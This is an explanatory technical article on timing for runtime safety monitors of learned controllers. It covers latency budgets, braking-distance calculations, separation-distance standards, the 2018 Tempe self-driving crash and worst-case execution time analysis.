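# Latency budgets and timing guarantees for runtime safety monitors on AI controllers

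## How runtime safety monitors work and why their timing matters

A runtime safety monitor is software that watches the controller of a physical machine during operation and overrides it when its commands would lead to harm. Engineers call this practice runtime assurance. It matters most for machines with a learned controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such controllers are often too complex to prove safe. Engineers can instead verify the monitor, and usually also a simpler backup controller, which does not get harder as the learned controller grows more complex. The monitor protects the machine only if it finishes its check while there is still time to prevent the harm.

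### One cycle of a control loop

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) fitted a monitor to a wheeled robot meant to deliver parcels along pavements. The robot can drive at up to 1.5 m/s and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. Its learned controller was trained to imitate examples of driving, a method called behavioural cloning. Its backup controller uses a well-understood geometric rule that steers towards a point further along the path. The robot reads its sensors and issues one command every 50 ms, a fixed interval called the control period.

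A cycle begins with an estimate of the robot's state, which is its distance from the path and its heading relative to the path. The learned controller uses this estimate to propose a command, consisting of a forward speed and a turning rate. The monitor predicts where the command would take the robot and tests whether the backup controller could still bring it back from there without crossing the 1 m limit. If so, the motors receive the proposed command. Otherwise, they receive the backup controller's command, and the backup stays in charge until the robot is close to the path again. The motors hold whichever command they receive until the next cycle.

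All of this has to fit into a 50 ms period. The monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms in the slowest case, which is about 8% of the period. The slowest check took almost 150 times as long as the average one, and safety depends on the slowest. Even slower checks may occur, because tests cannot cover every case.

Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, here between the sensor reading and the command. Jitter is the variation in that delay from one cycle to the next. A deadline is the latest time at which a result is still useful, often the end of the control period. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes repeating tasks with deadlines of this kind. In a hard real-time system, a single missed deadline counts as a failure, while in a soft one, such as a video call, a late result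 is just less useful. Safety monitors on fast-moving machines are usually hard real-time systems.

Learned controllers also have deadlines. Many current robot policies produce a short sequence of actions at a time, and *PhyAI* (2026), a paper on running such policies in real time, notes that the sequence is useful only if it arrives before the handoff to the robot. Even a fast model can act on old camera frames that have waited in a queue, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring the age of the observation behind each command.

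### Why a correct verdict can come too late

A machine can still be undamaged when it is too late to prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no brake can stop it in that distance. It will reach the wall in about 14 ms, less than a third of the delivery robot's control period. A monitor that tested only for contact would not detect a problem until the crash.

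Monitors therefore check whether the current state is in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, work this out for a small rover whose backup controller starts by braking as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 0.2 m at its top speed of 0.8 m/s with a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². The rover must also stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle, and a further 0.01 m allows for objects that stick out between two sensors. At top speed, a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

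Suppose the rover is driving straight at an obstacle 0.41 m away, and the monitor correctly detects that it must brake. If braking starts 0.1 s late, the rover travels an extra 8 cm and stops inside its 0.2 m safety margin. If braking starts 0.25 s late, the rover uses up the whole margin. With any longer delay, it can hit the obstacle even though the monitor's output was correct and the brakes worked as designed.

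The recoverable set depends on what the backup controller can do. Phan and colleagues also studied an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin from the body, so the most the backup can do is switch off the pump. A state is therefore recoverable if blood glucose will stay above the dangerous level with the pump off. An overdose may push the patient out of the recoverable set long before the glucose reading looks alarming.

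Because a command takes effect over time, a monitor also has to look ahead. The reachable set contains every state the system could enter within a given time, allowing for uncertainty. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the monitor checks. Jäger and colleagues found that a horizon of one control period was enough in an idealised simulation, where the robot never strayed more than 1 m from its path in 4,000 runs with an injected steering fault. With the same horizon, the real robot, whose motion departed from the simple model, strayed by between 5.4 m and 11.4 m during circular test drives with injected faults. A horizon of ten periods, or half a second, kept the robot within the 1 m limit when it had one backup controller, but not always when the monitor could choose between two. A horizon of fifteen periods kept the deviation below 0.69 m in every circular test, but it also made the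 monitor hand over to the backup earlier.

A monitor that checks less often needs a larger safety margin. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify monitors for uncrewed aircraft, assuming that each monitor samples at least once every τ seconds. In one of their cases, two aircraft fly towards each other, each at no more than speed V, and must stay a distance D apart. The backup manoeuvre is a sidestep with acceleration A, which takes √(2D/A) seconds to open a gap of D. The untrusted controller may remain in control only while the gap ahead exceeds D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)). The sampling interval adds 2Vτ to this required distance. For two aircraft limited to 20 m/s, checking every half second instead of every tenth of a second adds 16 m.

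Timing has been critical in at least one real emergency. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in little more than three seconds at the dive's average rate.

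### Three ways to intervene

The delivery robot's monitor switches controllers. Designs of this type follow the Simplex architecture, in which decision logic passes control from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. The decision is a yes or no, so the check may need no more computation than testing whether a predicted state lies in a stored region. The disadvantage is that switching is abrupt. A car whose monitor can only brake at full force is safe but unpleasant to ride in, and a system near the boundary may switch back and forth between its two controllers. Designers limit this by latching the switch, so that the backup stays in control until a stricter condition for release holds.

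Unlike a switching monitor, a safety filter alters the controller's command. In the common form that Hobbs and colleagues present, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find, among the commands that satisfy the safety constraints, the one closest to what the controller requested. If a robot is heading for an obstacle at 1.5 m/s, a filter might reduce its speed to 1.2 m/s, where a switching monitor would have applied the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues credit filters with smooth corrections, but Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off rapidly and make the commands chatter. They also note that for some machines the optimisation is so hard that engineers struggle to bound its running time. A monitor that uses a precomputed region to decide when to switch largely avoids that timing problem.

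The remaining option is to restrict the controller's available actions with a monitor called a shield. Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. Designers usually derive a shield from a formal model of the system and a written safety specification. If a robot on a grid were facing a ledge, the shield would remove "forward" and leave the other moves available. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses, which lets part of the work happen ahead of time, while others replace an unsafe choice afterwards. The method suits systems with a finite number of states and actions, so a continuous machine first needs a simplified finite model.

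A controller can also come to depend on its monitor. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum while a filter replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the controllers learned only from the replacements. When tested afterwards, they produced an unrecoverable action from every one of 1,000 starting positions. Controllers that were penalized for such actions during training produced none. A late check is therefore far more dangerous when the controller has learned only from the filter's replacements.

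### From Simplex to neural networks

The usual reference for Simplex is Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarises Simplex as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Sha and colleagues had already described Simplex in 1995 as a way to upgrade the software of factories and defence systems without shutting them down. They demonstrated it on a computer balancing an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to insert bugs into the control program while it ran.

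Timing was part of the design from the start. The 1995 report warns that a faulty program may use more processor time than expected and leave too little for the trusted one. It proposes either metering the processor time that untrusted programs use or giving the safety program higher priority. For a version with three computers monitoring one another, Sha and colleagues also proved that once a violation by the computer in charge becomes detectable, the others remove it within twice the longest sampling period in the group.

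Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later explained the principle with a sorting program. Engineers who have verified a slow sorting method but not a fast one can still use the fast one if they prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items, check that its output is in order, and set a timer. If the answer is wrong or the timer runs out first, the slow method sorts the items instead, so a late answer is treated the same as a wrong one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can stabilise.

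In the original Simplex, an untrusted controller that had been switched off stayed off until a person re-enabled it. That suits a faulty software upgrade better than a neural network that makes an occasional mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains the network while the backup is in control. In their rover experiment, the backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. The team then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865.

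Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose keeping the same basic arrangement for much larger models, with a Simplex layer as the runtime safeguard for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. They also suggest that the written contract for each learned component should state that component's latency bounds.

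### Cautious and unsafe simplifications

An exact check is often too slow for the control period, so engineers approximate it. They may store the recoverable set as a simple shape, shorten the prediction horizon or test fewer points along a predicted path. Safety depends on whether the approximation can accept unsafe actions or can only reject safe ones.

A cautious simplification errs only by rejecting safe commands. The degree to which a monitor does this is its conservatism. Phan and colleagues use a cautious simplification to decide when their rover's network may take over again from a less capable backup. Instead of simulating what the network is about to do, they assume that the rover will travel at top speed for the next five time steps and then need its full braking distance. The monitor then only has to check whether the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The network could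 safely take over sooner if the rover were moving slowly or turning away from the obstacle, so the only loss is extra time under the backup.

Some simplifications can make a monitor miss danger. A computer predicts a path by calculating a finite number of points along it, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the path can leave the safe region between two points that both pass the test. For example, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 75 cm in half a second, so a monitor that tests its position only at half-second intervals can miss a narrow post between two tested points. Testing more points shrinks the gap but takes longer. Alternatively, the monitor can require extra clearance around every tested point. No part of the path lies more than 37.5 cm from a tested point, so a monitor that requires more clearance than that cannot miss the post. This check is just as fast, but it rejects some safe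 routes.

Designers sometimes choose the less cautious option. The monitor of Jäger and colleagues estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. If the waypoints cover only a short stretch of path, noise in the data causes needless interventions. A longer stretch averages out the noise, but the monitor can then underestimate a sudden bend and let a dangerous command through. The team used the long stretch on the physical robot to avoid false alarms.

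False alarms can undermine safety when people can switch the monitor off. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable it. Its designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. They also had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. These flights led to a rule that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the terrain.

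## How much time a monitor has

The last moment at which a machine can still avoid harm depends on its speed, its brakes and its distance from the hazard. Engineers work backwards from that moment to set a latency budget, which limits how long each step may take, from sensing the hazard through the monitor's check to the actuator's response.

### The steps between sensing and braking

For example, suppose a car with a learned controller is approaching a stopped vehicle, and the car's backup controller applies the brakes. Seven delays occur before the car brakes at full strength, and the table gives illustrative worst cases for six of them.

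| Step | What happens | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The sensor scans the road and its software locates the obstacle | 20 ms |
| Transport | A network carries the result to the monitor's computer | 5 ms |
| Waiting | The result waits for the next control cycle to start | 100 ms |
| Check | The monitor decides whether to intervene | to be found |
| Switch | Control passes to the backup controller | 5 ms |
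| Backup computation | The backup controller works out a braking command | 5 ms |
| Actuator response | Brake pressure builds up | 80 ms |

If an obstacle comes into view just after the monitor has read its inputs, the monitor cannot react until the next cycle, so the wait can last a full control period, which is 100 ms here. This wait is easy to overlook because it isn't caused by a slow program. The six known steps add up to 215 ms.

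In a real system the chain may run through several machines. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (De Niza, Andersson and Moreno) describes a monitor that kept a small drone inside a virtual fence. Cameras filmed reflective dots on the drone, a desktop computer calculated its position from the video, and a network carried the position to a laptop that checked each command. Each transfer between machines adds delay, and other programs on the same processor can delay the check further. The position is also slightly out of date when the check begins, which some reinforcement-learning shields explicitly account for.

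### The braking condition

Let d be the distance to the hazard, v the speed, t the total delay and a the deceleration. The car covers v·t before it starts to brake, and its braking distance is v²/(2a), as for the rover. It stops in time if

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

The longest delay the car can afford is therefore

t = (d − v²/(2a)) / v

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and is 14 m from the obstacle. Braking takes 10 m, which leaves 4 m for all the delays. The car covers 4 m in 0.4 s. The other steps take 215 ms, so the check has 185 ms.

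The control period sets a second limit. If each check must finish before the next one starts, a 100 ms period lets the check use only 100 ms of its 185 ms. A longer period gives the check more time but also lengthens the wait before it. If the check uses the whole period, each extra millisecond of period uses two milliseconds of the budget, one for the wait and one for the check. The remaining five steps take 115 ms, so the longest period that fits the budget is about 142 ms.

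Speed strongly affects how much time the check has, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 12 m/s, braking alone needs 14.4 m, so the car cannot stop in time even with no delay. At 11 m/s, the car can stop in time only if the total delay is at most 173 ms. The other steps already take 215 ms, so even an instant check would be too late. At 9 m/s, the check has about 440 ms, more than twice as long as at 10 m/s.

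Engineers can also use the calculation in reverse to limit the speed. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a monitor that converts the distance to a hazard, such as a red light, into the highest speed from which the car can still stop. The formula, √(2ad), gives 11.8 m/s for the car in the example, but with a delay of 0.4 s the safe speed is only 10 m/s. Because the formula has no delay term, the distance used in it must already allow for the delay. For vehicles ahead, the monitor uses a separate rule that includes actuation delay. That rule also takes account of the distance the other vehicle will cover if it is moving in the same direction, but not if it is oncoming.

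The braking condition assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but the learned controller is still in charge then and may be accelerating. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous driving scenarios, uses a safe-distance rule that allows for this by adding the greatest possible gain in speed during the reaction time. If the example car can accelerate at 2 m/s², its total budget falls from 400 ms to 278 ms, which leaves 63 ms for the check. However, the rule can overestimate the distance that a car needs in a near miss.

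De Niza and colleagues apply the same logic to the drone's fence. They add the distance the drone can fly in one control period to the distance it can drift after a correction. The monitor steers the drone away from any side of the fence that is closer than this sum.

### Why averages are not enough

Suppose the check takes 60 ms on average but occasionally takes 300 ms. The average total delay is 275 ms, well within the 400 ms budget, but the time saved by earlier fast checks doesn't make up for a slow one. When the check takes 300 ms, the total delay is 515 ms, and the car travels 5.15 m before it starts to brake. It then needs another 10 m to stop but has less than 9 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.4 m/s.

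A latency budget therefore adds up the longest time each step can take. The seven steps may never all be at their slowest together, so this sum may overestimate the real worst case. Engineers can reduce the total only if they can show that certain steps are never slow together.

Some engineers use a high percentile instead. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the slow tail of the control loop's timing rather than its mean. In one of its hypothetical examples, a camera update leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but raises the 99th percentile of its loop time from 72 ms to 128 ms. The deadline is 100 ms, so the update makes the robot unsafe. A 99th percentile is still a weaker guarantee than a worst case, because one cycle in a hundred may be slower. A robot that runs ten cycles a second reaches such a cycle about every ten seconds.

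Errors in position, speed and braking also reduce the budget. A safe calculation has to assume that the obstacle is as close, the car as fast and the brakes as weak as the known errors allow. The next table adds these assumptions to the example one at a time.

| Assumption | Total delay allowed | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| All values exact | 400 ms | 185 ms |
| Obstacle 0.5 m closer than measured | 350 ms | 135 ms |
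| Car also 0.3 m/s faster than measured | 281 ms | 66 ms |
| Brakes also 10% weaker than expected | 166 ms | none |

Each error is at most 10%, but together they leave no time for a check. Better sensors or a more reliable estimate of the road's grip can therefore free as much time as faster software.

### Timing in safety standards

Standards for factory robots apply the same reasoning to a person walking towards a machine. They call the method speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows or stops as the person approaches. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. For a robot that brakes at a constant rate, Yang and colleagues give it as

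S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, which covers every delay before braking, and T_s is the time the robot takes to stop once braking starts. The first term is the distance the person walks before the robot has stopped. The second and third are the distances the robot travels before and during braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in both positions.

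In a worked example from Yang and colleagues, a person and a robot approach each other at 1.6 m/s and 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s², so the required distance between them is 1.90 m. A reaction 60 ms slower adds 0.156 m, because the gap closes at 2.6 m/s. If wear or a heavy load reduces braking to 1.2 m/s², that adds 0.70 m, which even an instant reaction would not fully offset. With both changes and another 0.10 m for poorer sensing, the required distance is about 2.86 m. A team still using 1.90 m would wrongly treat a 2.0 m gap as safe.

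The separation formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The second edition of ISO 10218-2, published in February 2025 as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), incorporates most of that specification and covers the separation distance in Annex L. The annex is normative, so compliance with the standard requires it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, count this integration among the main changes from the 2011 edition. Slovakia, for example, will not withdraw its national version of the 2011 edition until 31 March 2027, according to *Robotics* (2025), a publication of the country's standards office, ÚNMS SR.

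ISO 10218-2 applies only to industrial robots in workplaces. It excludes service robots that the public can approach, so the makers of a pavement delivery robot cannot rely on it for a separation distance.

The formula gives a shorter separation distance when engineers put less cautious numbers into it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies it to a robot arm with a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s. It uses a maximum approach speed of 0.8 m/s for people because the workspace is small. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety sensors, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. Using 1.6 m/s would add 18 cm to the required separation.

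Stopping time can be hard to establish too. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the ISO 13855 formula to place a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when a person breaks one. Each extra 100 ms of total stopping time moves the curtain 16 cm further from the robot. A humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so the calculation uses the longest time measured in tests, and the resulting distance is not certified. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's.

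A fixed stop zone must be large enough for the robot's fastest motion, even when the robot is barely moving. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a less conservative system that recalculates the protective distance every 0.1 s and surrounds each part of the arm with a sphere that grows as the arm speeds up. With this system, production took 11% longer than with no safety stops. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm between calculations, so the reaction time has to include that 0.1 s.

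Another option is to slow the robot before stopping it. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot runs at full speed while a wide warning zone is empty, slows steadily as a person crosses that zone, and stops when the person reaches an inner one. A slower robot needs less distance to stop, which leaves more time for the remaining steps. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead builds the reaction and braking phases into a safety filter.

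For road vehicles, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 sets the limit as the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval, but the monitor should get only part of it. In the braking example, a car that never brakes reaches the obstacle after 1.4 s, but its brakes must take effect within 0.4 s, so the other second is not available for computation.

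*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can usually record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. For a collision, a braking calculation can replace part of that judgement.

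Aircraft have a standard practice for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269. The time an aircraft monitor has depends on the recovery manoeuvre, such as the sidestep that Slagel and colleagues analysed or the F-16's roll and pull-up.

The definition in ISO 26262 also measures time from the occurrence of a fault. But a learned controller can issue a dangerous command even when every component is working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards in road vehicles. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much time such a system can lose without any component failing.

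### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and one operator was on board to supervise. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

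| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
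| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software places a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 s later.

Most of the available time had passed before the deliberate delay began. Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the radar first detected her, she was about 107 m from the car. At the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s², the car needed 28 m to stop, which left about 4.0 s for all the delays, but the software took 4.4 s to recognise the emergency.

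Uber called the deliberate delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. For one second, or until the operator took over, the software held back the brakes while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

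If the emergency persisted after that second, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would not have stopped in time even without the delay. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and needed about 27 m to stop, braking at 7 m/s². Without the delay, the software would still have judged the collision unavoidable and would not have braked hard. The alert and gradual slowdown would have started a second earlier, but the operator would still have had too little time, because stopping the car would have taken about two seconds even at full braking.

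The delay mattered more because of Uber's other design choices. Even if the software had braked immediately to reduce the severity of the crash, its limit on how quickly braking could build up meant that reaching full force would have taken up to 1.4 s, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Immediate braking with that change would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Slowing the car would also have given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

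Volvo's simulations support the view that a crash was still avoidable at about this point. The car came with its own emergency braking, which would have served as an independent monitor. Uber disabled it during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 s before impact, only 0.2 s before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they may overstate how well the system would have worked on the road.

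The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, not the delay, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

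The board also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent. The pedestrian, whose blood contained drugs that can impair judgement, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department had not overseen automated-vehicle testing sufficiently. The board accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system that still produced false alarms. But it criticised combining that delay with not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and found that together they had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

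Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. In its own simulation of the accident, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That software also recognised the pedestrian much earlier, so the simulation does not show how much removing the delay helped. Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Braking from that speed takes less than a third of the distance needed at 45 mph, so the software had far more time to confirm a hazard before it had to brake hard.

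## Proving how long a check can take

The delivery robot's slowest recorded check took 4.13 ms, but a latency budget must use a time that the check will never exceed. The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on given hardware, over all permitted inputs and hardware states. Engineers can rarely find the exact WCET. Tests give the maximum observed execution time, which may be below the WCET, while analysis gives an upper bound, which should be at or above it.

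A bound must be safe, meaning the program never exceeds it, and it should be tight, meaning close to the true worst-case execution time. A loose bound can force engineers to buy a faster processor or simplify a check that would have finished in time. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, the standard survey of the field by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, points out that no method can bound every program. Such a method would also settle whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by limiting the number of passes through every loop. They also ban recursion, in which a function calls itself, or limit its depth.

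### How static analysis works

Static analysis calculates a bound on a program's execution time without running it. Most tools start from the compiled program, because compilers rearrange and remove code, and only the compiled program contains the memory addresses that affect timing.

The first step is to recover the control-flow graph, a map of every route through the program. Each node is a basic block, a sequence of instructions that the processor always enters at the first instruction and leaves at the last. Each arrow is a possible jump from one block to another. Jumps whose destination the program calculates as it runs are the hardest to map, and a missing arrow could leave out the slowest route.

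Next, the tool finds the maximum number of times each loop can run. It works out the range of values each variable can take and looks for a counter. If a counter starts at 0, rises by 1 on each pass and ends the loop at 20, the loop can run at most 20 times. Where the tool finds no limit, the programmer has to supply one, and a limit that is too low makes the final bound unsafe. The same analysis can exclude impossible routes, such as one that requires the speed to be both above and below 1 m/s.

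The third step is to find the longest time each block can take on the chosen processor. This is difficult because the time depends on what the processor did earlier. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions and data. If an instruction isn't in the cache, the processor has to fetch it from the slower main memory. The tool therefore works out which instructions are certain to be in the cache at each point, whatever route the program took, and counts only those fetches as fast. Many processors also have a pipeline, which starts one instruction before the previous one has finished, so the tool has to model how neighbouring instructions overlap.

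On some processors, a timing analysis tool can underestimate the worst case if it assumes a cache miss whenever it is unsure, because a hit can make the program as a whole slower. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this effect, called a timing anomaly, on the Motorola ColdFire 5307. This processor predicts which way the program will branch and fetches instructions in advance. After a cache hit, it has time to fetch the wrong instructions, which push useful ones out of the cache. A miss can leave no time for those fetches, which would have delayed the program more than the miss does, so the program finishes sooner. For such processors, a tool has to analyze both the hit and the miss, and the number of cases can grow very large.

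The last step is to find the slowest route through the whole graph. Tools usually do this with integer linear programming, a method for maximising a sum when the unknowns are whole numbers and the constraints are linear.

### A worked path calculation

A small monitor might predict up to 20 points along a robot's path and test each one for a collision. If the nearest obstacle is far away, a quick distance test is enough. Otherwise, the monitor runs a detailed test. For each block of code, the table gives an illustrative longest time in processor cycles and the number of times the block runs on the slowest route through the program.

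| Block | What it does | Cycles | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the robot's state | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| B | Check whether any points remain | 5 | 21 | 105 |
| C | Predict a point and find the nearest obstacle | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| D | Quick test | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Detailed test | 90 | 20 | 1,800 |
| F | Move on to the next point | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| G | Report the verdict | 20 | 1 | 20 |

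With two possible tests at each of 20 points, the monitor has more than a million full-length routes. Integer linear programming avoids listing them. Let x_A be the number of times block A runs, and so on for the other blocks. The solver maximises

40x_A + 5x_B + 60x_C + 15x_D + 90x_E + 10x_F + 20x_G

subject to these constraints:

- x_A = 1 and x_G = 1, because the monitor starts and finishes once.
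- x_B = x_A + x_F, because the program reaches B either from the start or at the end of a pass.
- x_B = x_C + x_G, because the program leaves B either to test another point or to finish.
- x_C = x_D + x_E = x_F, because every pass includes exactly one of the two tests.
- x_C ≤ 20x_A, because the loop runs at most 20 times.

The maximum is 3,365 cycles, or about 21 µs on a 160 MHz processor. Without the last constraint, the solver could keep adding passes and there would be no maximum. *A Unified Framework for Quantitative Cache Analysis* (2025) gives the general form, which counts how often the program takes each arrow instead of how often it runs each block. The solver must find the true maximum, because any smaller value would come from a route that isn't the slowest, and the bound would be too low.

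Engineers can lower the bound by changing the program. Suppose the monitor may run the detailed test only five times per check and must use the quick test with a larger safety margin after that. The extra constraint x_E ≤ 5 lowers the bound by a third, to 2,240 cycles, ignoring the few cycles needed to keep count. In exchange, the monitor will reject some safe paths that pass near many obstacles.

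These figures assume that all the instructions are already in the cache. In *LLTA*, Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026) present a free analysis tool for two inexpensive microcontrollers. They measured that a cache miss on one of them, the ESP32-C6, takes about 347 cycles. If the instructions that run on every pass of the example loop fill ten lines of the cache, loading them once takes 3,470 cycles, more than everything else in the example combined. The instructions may not be in the cache on the first pass, so a tool that treats all 20 passes alike would have to assume they are loaded every time, which adds 69,400 cycles. Tools therefore usually analyse the first pass separately from the rest.

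### How close the bounds come

Hölscher and colleagues compared their tool's bounds with measurements of standard test programs. On the ESP32-C6, every bound the tool reported as safe exceeded the longest measured time, but by widely varying amounts.

| Program | Longest measured time (cycles) | Bound (cycles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transform (jfdctint) | 2,288 | 2,590 | 1.1 |
| Matrix multiplication (matmult) | 99,815 | 143,211 | 1.4 |
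| Bubble sort (bsort100) | 83,272 | 256,785 | 3.1 |
| Quicksort (qsort-exam) | 3,232 | 1,185,475 | 367 |

The image transform and the matrix multiplication do the same work whatever numbers they receive, so their slowest path is close to their usual one. Quicksort's path depends on its data, so the analysis has to allow for combinations of long loops that may never occur together. The tests ran each program on only one input, so untested, slower inputs may also explain part of the gap between the calculated limit and the measured time.

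A bound is only as reliable as the hardware model behind it. Wilhelm and colleagues note that manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to build and check such a model. Hölscher and colleagues measured the execution time of each instruction themselves and warn that any error in those measurements would carry over unnoticed into every bound. Their tool does not model pipelines, so it only works for simple processors. The commercial tool aiT covers more complex ones, but it is priced for the safety certification market.

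### What measurement can guarantee

When Wilhelm and colleagues wrote their survey, most of industry relied on measurement. Engineers run the program many times on difficult inputs, take the longest time and add a safety margin, often 20%. They choose the margin mostly from past experience. Suppose no test run of the example monitor needed more than eight detailed tests. The longest measured time would be 2,465 cycles, and a 20% margin would raise it to 2,958, still below the 3,365 cycles the monitor can take.

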